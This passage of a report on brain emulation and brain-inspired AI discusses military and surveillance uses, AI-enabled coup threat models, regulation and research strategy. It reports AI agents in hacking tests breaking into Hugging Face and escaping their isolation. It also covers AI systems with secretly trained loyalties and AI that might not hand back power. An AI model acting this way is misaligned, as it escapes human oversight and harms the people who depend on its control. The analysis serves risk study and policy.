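Surveillance staff can also resist by telling the public about their work. Edward Snowden, for example, revealed XKeyscore, a tool that American analysts use to search intercepted communications. Copies of a loyal analyst would be much less likely to reveal anything.

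Copying soldiers could make it much more likely that all of them obey an order. Suppose each soldier has a 10% chance of refusing to fire on a crowd. If 100 soldiers decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. If 100 identical copies of one soldier receive the order in the same circumstances, they will probably all make the same choice, so the chance that all of them obey is about 90%.

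Real soldiers train together to obey and watch what the others do, so their decisions aren't independent. This is one reason armies have carried out many massacres, and it makes the true difference smaller than the calculated one. But one person's refusal can also encourage others to refuse, which can't happen among copies that all obey.

A human-like mind might refuse orders, which could lead a designer who wanted an obedient weapon to avoid emulations. If the copied soldier had strong principles, the whole army would have them. But the owner could restart a copy after each refusal and try a different explanation for the order. If each explanation had an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 20 would work is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The owner could then give the successful explanation to every copy. A copy of someone with a firm rule against firing on civilians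 might refuse all 20 times, but the owner could still edit it or copy someone else.

Forethought describes four ways in which a small group could use military AI to take over a country:

1. A leader persuades the armed forces to buy systems that put the leader's orders above the law.
2. A developer secretly makes the systems loyal to someone outside the chain of command.
3. An attacker hacks systems that the armed forces already use.
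4. A group uses AI to design and build its own weapons before anyone can stop it.

The first three could happen only after armed forces had replaced many soldiers with AI. They would not need to replace all of them, since past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way. All four depend on AI much more capable than any that existed when Forethought published its analysis in April 2025.

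Brain models would make it easier in one respect to build an AI with a hidden loyalty. A developer has to train such a loyalty into an ordinary AI without leaving evidence, but could create an emulation by copying an officer who already had one. Forethought recommends that auditors look for hidden loyalties in an AI's training data and in the code that trained it. For an emulation, the equivalent of training data is the copied person's life, most of which nobody recorded.

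Automation could also weaken resistance after a coup. A general strike puts little pressure on a government whose workers are machines, and a ruler could replace even the people who had helped to stage the takeover. But the ruler would then depend entirely on the machines. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the Forethought analysis, argued that anyone who automates a coup has to trust the AI to hand over power and can't easily use people to control it. Copies of an ambitious general would pose the same danger, because once they held all the weapons, they might decide they didn't need the ruler.

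Governments could preserve some chance that people will refuse orders by dividing control of military AI. Forethought recommends that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that some orders should need approval from several senior officials. Eckersley has suggested shutdown codes that work only when enough keyholders agree, although he noted that wrapping a drone's antenna in aluminium foil could block the signal. Dividing control is still a weak substitute for an army of people who can each refuse. If three officials each independently have a 10% chance of refusing an order, the chance that all three approve it is about 73%.

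### Would such a government last?

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that better surveillance would help totalitarian governments find dissidents but probably would not help those governments last longer. After Stalin's death, the Soviet Union kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Stalin and Mao were also very secure in power even while their policies were starving millions of people.

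In Caplan's view, the main weakness was succession. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to replace Stalin, killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping largely returned Chinese farming to private hands after Mao's death. Mikhail Gorbachev's moderate reforms grew until the Soviet Union fell apart. In each case, someone less committed to the old methods had risen to the top of the party.

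Caplan thinks contact with freer countries helped produce these doubters. Senior officials were especially likely to travel, and could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime could protect its officials' beliefs by cutting off the outside world, as Albania did, but it would then miss new ideas and fall behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would not have this problem.

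Caplan therefore worries most about technologies that would solve the problem of succession, such as brain scans that could expose secret doubters, drugs that make people docile, and treatments that let a leader live indefinitely. Brain models could have similar effects. If a ruler filled every senior post with copies of one loyal official and restarted them regularly, none of the possible successors would be a secret doubter, however much the copies saw of other countries.

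If Caplan is right, copying officials would do more to keep a dictatorship in power than copying watchers, and it would take far less computing. At the lower estimate of the number of synapses in the brain, a cluster of 200,000 chips has enough memory for about 20 emulations. That is enough for a small ruling committee, although the emulations would think very slowly with current software.

Obedient copies could make a government worse at noticing danger. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler planned to invade, and Caplan argues that people under totalitarian rule are afraid to report bad news. A ruler who selected copies for loyalty might get advisers who were just as reluctant to disagree and who all overlooked the same things.

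Caplan acknowledges that the historical evidence for his theory is thin. There have been few totalitarian governments, and he counts the Soviet bloc's collapse as basically a single observation because it was so interconnected. He gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate rises to 25% if the number of countries falls to one, and drops to 0.1% if that number doesn't fall. These estimates are personal judgements, and he did not take brain models into account.

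Caplan doubted that a country with a breakthrough in AI could keep it to itself long enough to dominate the others. Forethought is more worried, because AI that speeds up its own development could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous advantage. Any such acceleration would probably be slower for emulations than for other AI.

### Does the danger depend on who can steal computers?

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) is the most direct analysis of these risks. It concludes that the danger probably depends on the order in which the necessary technologies arrive and on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security.

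They think it would generally be safer for emulation to arrive sooner, because computers would be slower and the effects more gradual. If peak processing power keeps tripling every two years, a ten-year delay would make a cluster with the same number of chips about 240 times as powerful (3^5), and a ruler who could have run 100 emulations could run 24,000. But if the limit is the speed of reading memory, which grows 1.6-fold every two years, the increase would be only about tenfold.

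This argument has become harder to act on. Computers have improved greatly since 2014, but researchers still can't measure a brain well enough to emulate it. Each further year of delay means the first emulation will probably run on faster machines. Eckersley did consider that chips might stop improving before neuroscientists were ready, in which case further delay would make little difference. A very detailed emulation would also run slowly at first, even on a large cluster.

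Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer if researchers can scan brains before they fully understand them. If scanning came first, many people's scans could be waiting when someone worked out how to run them, so the first population of emulations would be larger and perhaps more varied. Variety would make it harder for copies of one person to dominate. If understanding came first, the owners of the first good scan might use all their computers to run copies of that person.

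Eckersley and Sandberg base their argument about security on how easily a brain emulation can turn computing power into workers or soldiers. Someone who steals a tank still needs a crew, but an emulation that seizes a data centre can fill it with copies of itself and use them to attack the next one. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can protect their processors' time as effectively as other property, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if thieves can easily take it.

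Whether openness is wise also depends on computer security. Publishing the methods and software makes emulation safer if computers are secure, presumably because no single group can monopolise it. Openness may be more dangerous if computers are deeply insecure, since anyone who stole enough processing power could run the software. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively thought that computers could be made secure, and favoured open research and free software.

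Four years later, Eckersley wrote that attackers had a significant advantage in cybersecurity. An incident in 2026 suggests that they may still have it, at least against ordinary defences. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

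The incident shows that AI can break into computers, but secretly keeping control of many of them is harder. A thief would need at least 10,000 chips to hold one spiking emulation in memory and run it, and the chips' owner would almost certainly notice. A brain-like AI that needed only one chip could hide much more easily. The condition that Eckersley and Sandberg identified is therefore more worrying for such an AI than for the emulations they were writing about.

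Defenders can use the same abilities. Forethought recommends that governments and AI companies use powerful hacking AI to find and fix weaknesses in critical systems before such AI becomes widespread. Until they have done so, the evidence favours caution about publishing everything. But complete secrecy would let a few people keep the most powerful systems for themselves, which Forethought regards as one of the main causes of coup risk. As a compromise, it proposes sharing capabilities that are too dangerous for the public with independent auditors, oversight bodies and other branches of government.

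Defenders can also copy their best people. If two countries have similar brain models and similar amounts of computing power, copying gives neither a lasting advantage, although it may make both more likely to strike first. A parliament with its own copies could investigate a president who has them. Ordinary citizens would be much weaker, because people who don't own a data centre can make little use of copying.

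## What are armed forces and intelligence agencies already doing with brain research, and what limits them?

Armed forces and intelligence agencies have paid for brain research for years, mostly to get software that recognises things in images as well as a person does, or computers that use very little power. No publicly known programme has tried to emulate a particular person, and none has produced a brain model close to strong AI. The rules that limit these organisations mostly cover what a weapon or surveillance system does, and have large gaps.

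### Mapping mouse cortex to help intelligence analysts

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, tried to make software recognise patterns as well as human analysts do. Its MICrONS programme aimed to do this by reverse-engineering the brain's algorithms, according to IARPA's *MICrONS*. A person who has seen one photograph of an unfamiliar vehicle can usually recognise it from another angle or in poor light, whereas software in the mid-2010s typically needed many labelled examples. The programme's map of mouse visual cortex is one of the largest in neuroscience.

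Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* reported that IARPA had set aside $100 million and recruited three teams to study how a cubic millimetre of brain computes and use their findings to improve machine learning. Quanta Magazine (2016) described the planned test, in which each algorithm would get an example of an unfamiliar item and have to find others like it among thousands of unlabelled images.

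The programme is now known for its map rather than for a better image recogniser, though it did produce some results in machine learning. For *Learning from Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019), Li, Brendel and colleagues recorded how neurons in mouse visual cortex responded to photographs, then trained an image classifier to treat two pictures as similar when the mouse's neurons responded to them similarly. The classifier was more accurate on noisy pictures and on pictures altered to fool it. This method used the mouse's neural responses but not its wiring, so it didn't need the expensive map.

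The mapped piece is about one five-hundredth of a mouse's brain and deals with vision. Even a complete account of its algorithms would leave out most of what a strong AI needs, such as planning and language.

### Chips modelled on neurons

DARPA, the American military's research agency, began its SyNAPSE programme in 2008 to develop electronics that could eventually match a brain in size and efficiency. In 2011 IBM, one of the contractors, said its long-term goal was a machine with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses that used one kilowatt and took up less than two litres.

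IBM's main result was TrueNorth, a chip that Merolla and colleagues described in *Science* in 2014. It has a million simple spiking neurons and 256 million synapses, divided among 4,096 cores. Each core stores its synapses next to the circuits that use them and does very little until a spike arrives. An ordinary processor uses much of its energy moving data to and from separate memory, so this layout saves a lot of power. TrueNorth could pick out objects in live video using 63 milliwatts.

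TrueNorth was still a long way from IBM's goal of 100 trillion synapses running on one kilowatt. That many synapses would take about 390,000 chips, which at 63 milliwatts each would use about 25 kilowatts. The chip also can't learn by itself, so engineers train a network on ordinary computers and then load the finished synapses onto the chip.

The US Air Force was an early user of the TrueNorth chip. In January 2017, *MIT Technology Review* reported a test in which TrueNorth had to distinguish ten kinds of military and civilian vehicle in radar images. TrueNorth and a small Nvidia processor were both right about 95% of the time, but TrueNorth used between a twentieth and a thirtieth of the power. In 2018 the Air Force Research Laboratory received a machine with 64 of the chips. Low power matters on a drone or satellite, where every watt adds weight or shortens the mission. But sorting vehicles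 into ten categories is a narrow task, and ordinary neural networks already did it equally well.

NorthPole, the successor to TrueNorth that IBM presented in 2023, runs conventional neural networks and does not use spikes. Like TrueNorth, it stores data beside the circuits that use it. At least for image recognition, IBM seems to have found this feature of the brain more useful than spikes.

More recent military work has similarly modest aims. In December 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory gave BrainChip, a maker of brain-inspired (neuromorphic) chips, a $1.8 million contract to run radar software on its chips, and the weapons maker Raytheon joined the work in 2025. Spinning rotors and moving limbs slightly change the frequency of a radar echo, and the software uses these changes to identify what the radar has detected.

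Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of American nuclear weapons, has larger machines. It received Intel's Hala Point in 2024 and a SpiNNaker2 system from the German company SpiNNcloud in 2025. Two Sandia researchers, Bradley Theilman and James Aimone, showed in 2025 that a spiking chip can solve the kind of equations engineers use to model stress and heat in solid objects. Their method could one day make weapons simulations cheaper to run, but it uses artificial neurons only for arithmetic and does not reproduce thought.

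| System | User or maker | Neurons | Synapses | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth, 2014 | IBM, for DARPA | 1 million | 256 million | 0.063 watts |
| 64 TrueNorth chips, 2018 | US Air Force | 64 million | 16 billion | about 10 watts |
| Hala Point, 2024 | Sandia | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | up to 2,600 watts |
| Darwin Monkey, 2025 | Zhejiang University | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 2,000 watts |
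| Human brain | – | 86 billion | at least 100 trillion | about 20 watts |

The largest of these machines has roughly a thousandth as many synapses as the brain and uses a hundred times as much power. Adding synapses would not make any of these machines intelligent, because nobody knows how to connect synapses so that a machine can think.

### Cameras that report only changes

An ordinary video camera reads every pixel at fixed intervals, even if nothing has moved. An event camera works more like the retina, because each pixel decides independently when to send a signal. The pixel remembers the brightness at its last report and sends a new one only when

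|ln(brightness now) − ln(brightness at last report)| ≥ C

If C is 0.2, a pixel sends a signal when its brightness rises by about 22% or falls by about 18%. The signal gives the pixel's position, the time to within microseconds, and whether the brightness went up or down.

This saves the most power when little is happening. Suppose a camera with 1,280 × 720 pixels watches a fence. An ordinary camera recording 30 frames a second at one byte per pixel produces about 28 million bytes a second. If one pixel in a thousand changes ten times a second, an event camera sends about 9,200 eight-byte reports a second. That is about 74,000 bytes, or nearly 400 times less data. The processor that analyses the pictures can also stay idle until something moves, so a hidden monitor could run much longer on a battery.

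On a moving drone, the whole view changes at once. If every pixel sent 20 signals a second, the event camera would produce about 147 million bytes a second, five times as much as the ordinary one. The event camera's main advantage on a drone is speed. A drone flying at 20 metres a second travels 67 centimetres between the frames of an ordinary camera, and could hit a wire before the next frame arrives. Falanga, Kleber and Scaramuzza (2020), at the University of Zurich, built a drone with event cameras that detected a moving obstacle and began to react in 3.5 milliseconds, fast enough to dodge a thrown ball.

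Armed forces are interested in both uses. In 2021 DARPA chose Raytheon, BAE Systems and Northrop Grumman to develop infrared event cameras under its FENCE programme. The target was for the sensor and its processor to use less than 1.5 watts together. The US Air Force Academy and Western Sydney University sent two event cameras to the International Space Station the same year.

A person who stands still largely disappears from the output of event cameras, which limits their use for surveillance. But the cameras don't reliably protect privacy, because software can reconstruct recognisable video from their data. They make a weapon or surveillance device more efficient, but bring it no closer to general intelligence.

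### China's aims and its demonstrated systems

China's government has made brain science part of its plans for AI. Its national brain project combines basic research on cognition with applied work on brain disease and brain-inspired AI. In *China AI-Brain Research* (2020), Hannas, Chang and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describe a nationwide effort since 2016 to merge AI with neuroscience through brain-inspired AI, connectomics, and devices that connect brains to computers. A 2023 CSET study, *China's Cognitive AI Research*, concluded from Chinese scientific papers that China's claim to be working towards general AI is sincere.

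In *Minds at War* (2020), Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military, found that Chinese officers and strategists expect brain science to matter in future wars. They write about gaining "cognitive dominance" over an enemy and about combining human and machine intelligence. Much of the evidence consists of speeches, articles and research plans. These are a good guide to what the People's Liberation Army wants, but they don't show that it has a working system.

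The systems that Chinese researchers have shown in public come mostly from universities and do much less. In 2019, a team at Tsinghua University used its Tianjic chip to control a riderless bicycle that kept its balance, followed spoken commands and avoided obstacles. Zhejiang University presented its Darwin Monkey computer in August 2025 and compared its number of neurons with a macaque's, but nobody has shown that it can do what a macaque can.

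American officials have sometimes suggested that China is further ahead. In December 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes, citing work that included "purported brain-control weaponry". The department didn't describe any such weapon. China and the United States may both have secret programmes, but the public record is much better evidence of China's ambitions than of its capabilities.

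### Why civilian funding didn't settle the matter in Europe

The European Union, by contrast, required research funded by its main programme at the time to focus only on civil applications. The Human Brain Project, which depended on that funding, committed to strictly civilian research. The Danish Board of Technology's *Citizens consulted on how to deal with possible dual use* says the project's results could still interest political, security, intelligence or military organisations.

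The project's ethics group addressed this problem in its Opinion on "Responsible Dual Use", published on 21 December 2018. "Dual use" usually means that something has both civilian and military uses. Under that definition, many of the uses people fear most, such as police tracking protesters, count as civilian. The Opinion therefore covered political, security, intelligence and military uses.

The Opinion defines research as being of concern if someone could use it in those areas to threaten people's peace, health, safety or well-being, or if researchers carry it out without responsible regard to such uses. Even researchers with good intentions and a civilian grant therefore have to think about who else might use their results. The group also wanted stronger oversight of military and intelligence uses, according to Research Professional News.

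The civilian-only funding rule can't keep published results out of military use, because it covers only what researchers do with the grant. The ethics group recognised that open science makes later uses harder to control. *Ethics and Society in Brain Research* (2023), the project's own collection, adds that the line between civilian and military research is blurred in practice. It notes that civilian and military funders can support the same work, and that armed forces can use research for civilian purposes.

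American and Swiss research shows that a project's funding source reveals little about how its results will later be used. IARPA paid for MICrONS to help intelligence analysts, but neuroscientists everywhere can now use its map to study the brain. The Zurich team made its drone dodge a ball, and an armed drone could use the same method to dodge a net. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Limits of Dual Use* therefore recommends that regulators identify specific harmful uses, and applies the argument to both the American BRAIN initiative and the European project.

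The Danish Board of Technology's *Responsible use of brain research and super computing technologies* reports that, after the Opinion, the Human Brain Project set up a working group to evaluate its research for dual-use concerns. The ethicists held workshops in which scientists helped write fictional scenarios of misuse, and the Danish Board of Technology consulted 2,289 people in 12 countries. These were sensible ways to make scientists think ahead. But the Opinion was not legally binding, and the working group had no authority over an army or company that downloaded the project's results.

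### American rules on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, an internal policy of the Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War. The 2023 version requires the weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

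On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the department 90 days to revise the directive and required a review every year after that. The new version must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". The deadline was 3 September, but no revised directive had appeared publicly by late November, so the older wording still appears to be in force.

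In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine for choosing targets, which Bloomberg obtained and NDTV covered in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that humans initiate actions in current systems, but that future systems will be ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. The change matters because if the operator reacts too slowly, a weapon that needs approval doesn't attack, but one that only needs monitoring does.

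A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The official was describing current practice, which the department can change.

On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply robotic systems, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes the command as still a concept, with a target date of 1 October 2027, although a small office that coordinates spending on autonomy is already operating. The US Army's related plans include autonomous combat vehicles, reconnaissance and resupply boats by the 2028 financial year, none of which needs a brain-inspired design.

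### The UN talks

International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. Whoever uses one must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Countries disagree about whether to add rules specific to these weapons. They have discussed this for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

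The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that governments instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. The committee wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and restrictions on the rest.

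About 100 countries at the talks wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto.

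Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could write one without the opponents, as campaigners and friendly governments did with landmines in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. A similar treaty might discourage the use of autonomous weapons, but it would not bind the countries most able to build them.

### European limits on surveillance

The EU's AI Act has some of the strictest rules on surveillance by AI, but it doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption covers private contractors as well as government agencies. If a company sells the same system to an army and a police force, the Act still applies to the police's use of it.

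The Act bans police from most uses of real-time biometric identification in public places, such as cameras that match the faces of passers-by against a list. Police may still use it to search for certain victims and missing people, prevent specific and imminent threats such as a terrorist attack, or find suspects in listed serious crimes, but they normally need permission from a court or an independent authority first. The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras, and using biometric data to infer someone's politics, religion or sexual orientation. These bans have applied since February 2025.

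A secret police force would probably claim the AI Act's national security exemption. It would still be subject to constitutional courts and human rights law, but not to the Act's specific bans.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Private companies have also tried to set limits. Anthropic sold its AI model, Claude, to the Pentagon under a policy that restricted some uses. By the company's account, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 and that September demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

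The Pentagon argued that a private company should not dictate how the armed forces operate. Anthropic replied, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, that current models aren't reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone and that AI-powered surveillance could threaten civil liberties. The phrase "lawful uses" leaves more room for surveillance than it may seem to, because American agencies can buy records of people's movements and online activity from data brokers without a warrant, and an AI could combine these into a detailed picture of someone's life.

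On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms, and the company refused on 26 February. He formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and on 6 March the department ordered it removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the court record, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The designation also stopped contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

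Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes her view that a department with real security concerns "could just stop using Claude". In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism.

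In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but noted that the company builds restrictions into Claude. It ruled that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter the model so that it would not perform tasks the department considered authorised, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges had "no quarrel" with the California decision, because the law they were applying concerned Anthropic's actions, not its motives.

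Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that under the ruling, a law aimed at hostile foreigners could be used against any government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

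The cases concern whether the Pentagon may exclude a supplier that won't let its AI be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance. Neither ruling decides whether the Pentagon may use AI in those ways. A company's refusal is also a weak limit, because the department can buy from a competitor that accepts its terms.

In the Washington ruling, the majority treated a system's built-in refusals as a possible security risk. If the ruling stands, a defence department could apply the same reasoning to brain models and reject an emulated officer who might disobey an unlawful order.

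### Does any rule depend on a system being brain-based?

None of these rules on weapons or surveillance depends on whether a system copies the brain. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that autonomous weapons are defined by what they do. Some don't use AI at all. The AI Act defines AI broadly enough to include a brain model and regulates it by purpose. The same rules therefore apply to a spiking chip that picks targets and an ordinary chip that does the same.

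This is mostly sensible, since it makes no difference to a civilian harmed by a weapon whether its designers borrowed from neuroscience. But the rules don't say whether a whole brain emulation's judgement would count as human. If an emulated officer approved every target, the owner might claim that the weapon was under human judgement. A court would probably take "human" to mean a living person, but negotiators could remove the doubt by writing that into the new UN instrument.

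The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate export controls on sensitive goods, has long covered "neural computers". It defines them as devices designed to mimic the behaviour of neurons, with hardware that can adjust its own connections in response to earlier data. The controls restrict sales abroad but not what a country does with its own machines. They also cover only hardware, so they would not apply to a brain emulation running on ordinary processors.

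## Should anyone try to build a brain model better than the human brain?

Someone could reasonably support emulating a human brain but oppose improving the emulation. A hospital, for example, might want an accurate copy of a brain to test treatments on, but have no use for one more intelligent than its doctors.

### The case for building an emulation

Some supporters think emulation would be safer than the alternatives. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares AI designed from scratch, AI that borrows the brain's principles, and emulation. Eth expects safety to follow a J-shaped curve as designs become more like a brain. Safety falls at first because borrowing a few of the brain's principles makes a system messier and harder to align with any chosen values. It is highest when the copy is close enough to include the original person's compassion.

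Eth also thinks a faulty emulation would be easier to deal with than other faulty AI. Brains tolerate small errors, and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in people. The first emulations would be about as able as humans, and he points out that none of the seven billion people then alive had taken over the world. That comparison is weak because none of those people could copy themselves. But he also argues that the brain's messy design would make an emulation slow to improve, giving people more time to stop a dangerous one.

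80,000 Hours adds that emulation should give more warning than other AI. Researchers will very probably emulate a worm before a person, so governments would have time to prepare. The dispute over Eon's fly suggests people may disagree about when the warning has come.

Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, argues for working out intelligence mathematically, from first principles, rather than modeling it on the brain, because programmers would then have to understand what they were building. He compares copying the brain's methods to copying a classmate's exam answers, which takes less understanding than working them out.

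Developers have mostly not followed Bostrom's advice. Today's leading AI systems are large trained networks, and their makers can't fully explain how they work. Emulation therefore looks better when compared with the AI companies are building than with the well-understood AI Bostrom hoped for.

Andregg of Eon Systems thinks that, by default, a few companies will build opaque AI and everyone else will hope it shares their values. He wants people to be able to take part as uploads, which would keep their memories and moral intuitions, be free from illness, and be able to run fast enough to keep up with AI.

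Uploads probably couldn't keep up for long with AI that isn't modeled on the brain. Bostrom says that even greatly enhanced biological brains couldn't match machines, because machines have much higher limits on information processing. An upload would escape the limits of living tissue but keep the brain's design, and Eth expects AI without that design to improve faster and go further. To keep pace, an upload might have to change so much that little of the original person would remain.

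Few people could afford to take part, either. On the earlier estimates, one spiking emulation needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips just to hold it in memory. At $20,000 a chip, that would cost $200 million to $2 billion per person. Prices would have to fall enormously before uploading could protect most of humanity from being left behind.

The medical case is more modest and easier to defend. Schons argues in his Asimov Press essay that researchers could run some experiments on an emulation before trying them on living subjects, which would be especially useful in mental health research. An emulation would also let them quickly test ideas about how firing neurons give rise to personality.

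Much of this benefit would come before anyone emulated a person. A Scientific American essay that is cautious about uploading notes that neuroscience and imaging also help with medicine, pollution monitoring and finding landmines. It concludes that the near-term benefits of this research probably outweigh the risks, though society may eventually need to restrict some of it.

### What if the research only half succeeds?

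The most serious objection to emulation research is that researchers would produce something dangerous long before they finished an emulation, even if a finished one could be very valuable. Bostrom expects that a project aiming at a perfect copy would first be able to make a "distorted human-ish mind". He thinks the project's discoveries would probably lead other developers to brain-like AI even earlier.

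Some opponents have developed this into a general case against the research. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A human emulation needs accurate models of many things, including several kinds of neuron, the chemistry that modulates them and the slow changes that allow learning.
2. Some of these are much harder to measure than others, so researchers will solve them one at a time over many years.
3. Anything that makes brains intelligent could also make other AI more capable, even if it comes from an incomplete emulation.
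4. AI companies are better than neuroscientists at turning such discoveries into products, and they don't need the parts of the brain that make people kind.
5. Emulation research is therefore harmful until it succeeds completely, and it will probably stop short of that.

Emulation researchers could try to avoid this by copying the brain without learning how it works. In practice, they would have to test models of single neurons and small circuits to find mistakes, and each accurate model would be useful to others. They could leave out the learning rules, which are probably the most valuable part for AI companies, but the emulation might then behave like a person for only half a minute and be of little use for tasks that take a day.

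They could also keep everything secret until the emulation worked. But a project on this scale would need many specialists over many years, and some would leave for other jobs. Competitors would also learn where to look just from hearing that a method had worked.

When researchers can't measure something about the brain, such as how a certain kind of synapse changes overnight, they may be tempted to fill the gap with machine learning, training a network until the whole model performs well. This weakens the safety case, because a model can perform well without working the way a human brain does. It could resemble a person at first and then gradually become stranger as its artificial learning rules took effect.

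Not all emulation companies treat the spread of brain algorithms as a danger. Andregg lists three purposes for emulation: medicine, uploading, and discovering the "intelligence algorithms that evolution invented." Opponents fear that these algorithms will be discovered before the other two purposes are achieved.

There is little sign so far that neuroscience does much to advance AI. IARPA's study of mouse cortex, for example, brought only modest gains in image recognition. Opponents can reply that neuroscience has given AI little because neuroscientists haven't yet learned much about how brains compute, and that this would change as an emulation got closer. The evidence fits both readings, so it is a better guide to the present danger, which is small, than to the future danger.

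The objection also applies more strongly to some research than others. A wiring diagram alone doesn't reveal the brain's learning rules. Byrnes, who fears brain-like AI more than most, supports connectomics, partly because maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem could help explain human social drives. If developers are going to build brain-like AI anyway, it would be better if they knew how to include those drives.

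Eth would speed up a different technology, probes small enough to record activity inside living synapses. He argues that emulation probably can't succeed without such probes, while brain-like AI might, since its designers can replace any process they don't understand with an algorithm of their own. Better probes should therefore help emulation more. Eth accepts that they would also help brain-like AI arrive before AI designed from scratch. He thinks this matters less, because emulation and brain-like AI would probably arrive close together, so a small speedup could more easily change which of those two comes first.

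This reasoning depends on Eth's 2017 guess about the order in which the technologies would arrive. Brain-like AI needs only some of the brain's principles and far less computing power than an emulation, so it may arrive well before emulation does. Good probes might then mainly help the developers of brain-like AI.

### Emulation first or other AI first?

Suppose researchers could choose whether brain emulation or another kind of AI came first. If emulation came first, it might not remove the danger from other AI, because someone would probably go on to build a more powerful system that didn't copy a brain. People would then have to get through two dangerous transitions. If other AI came first and turned out well, it could help people manage the arrival of emulations, so there would be only one dangerous transition.

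Bostrom makes this argument in his 2014 book. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, he concludes that emulation would probably make the first transition safer but that its effect on the total risk is unclear. Eth thinks developing emulation first would still be better, because emulations could help make the later AI safe.

A small calculation shows where they differ. Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe if people build other AI without help from emulations. Let *e* be the chance of catastrophe when emulations arrive, and *b* the chance of catastrophe when people and emulations later build other AI. The total risks are:

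- **Other AI first:** a
- **Emulation first:** 1 − (1 − e)(1 − b)

Emulation first is safer only if

b < (a − e) / (1 − e)

Nobody knows the real values, so these numbers are invented. If *a* is 30% and *e* is 10%, emulations must reduce the risk from later AI to below about 22%.

| Risk from later AI (b) | Total risk with emulation first | Compared with 30% for other AI first |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (emulations don't help) | 37% | worse |
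| 22% | 30% | about the same |
| 15% (emulations halve the risk) | 23.5% | better |
| 5% | 14.5% | much better |

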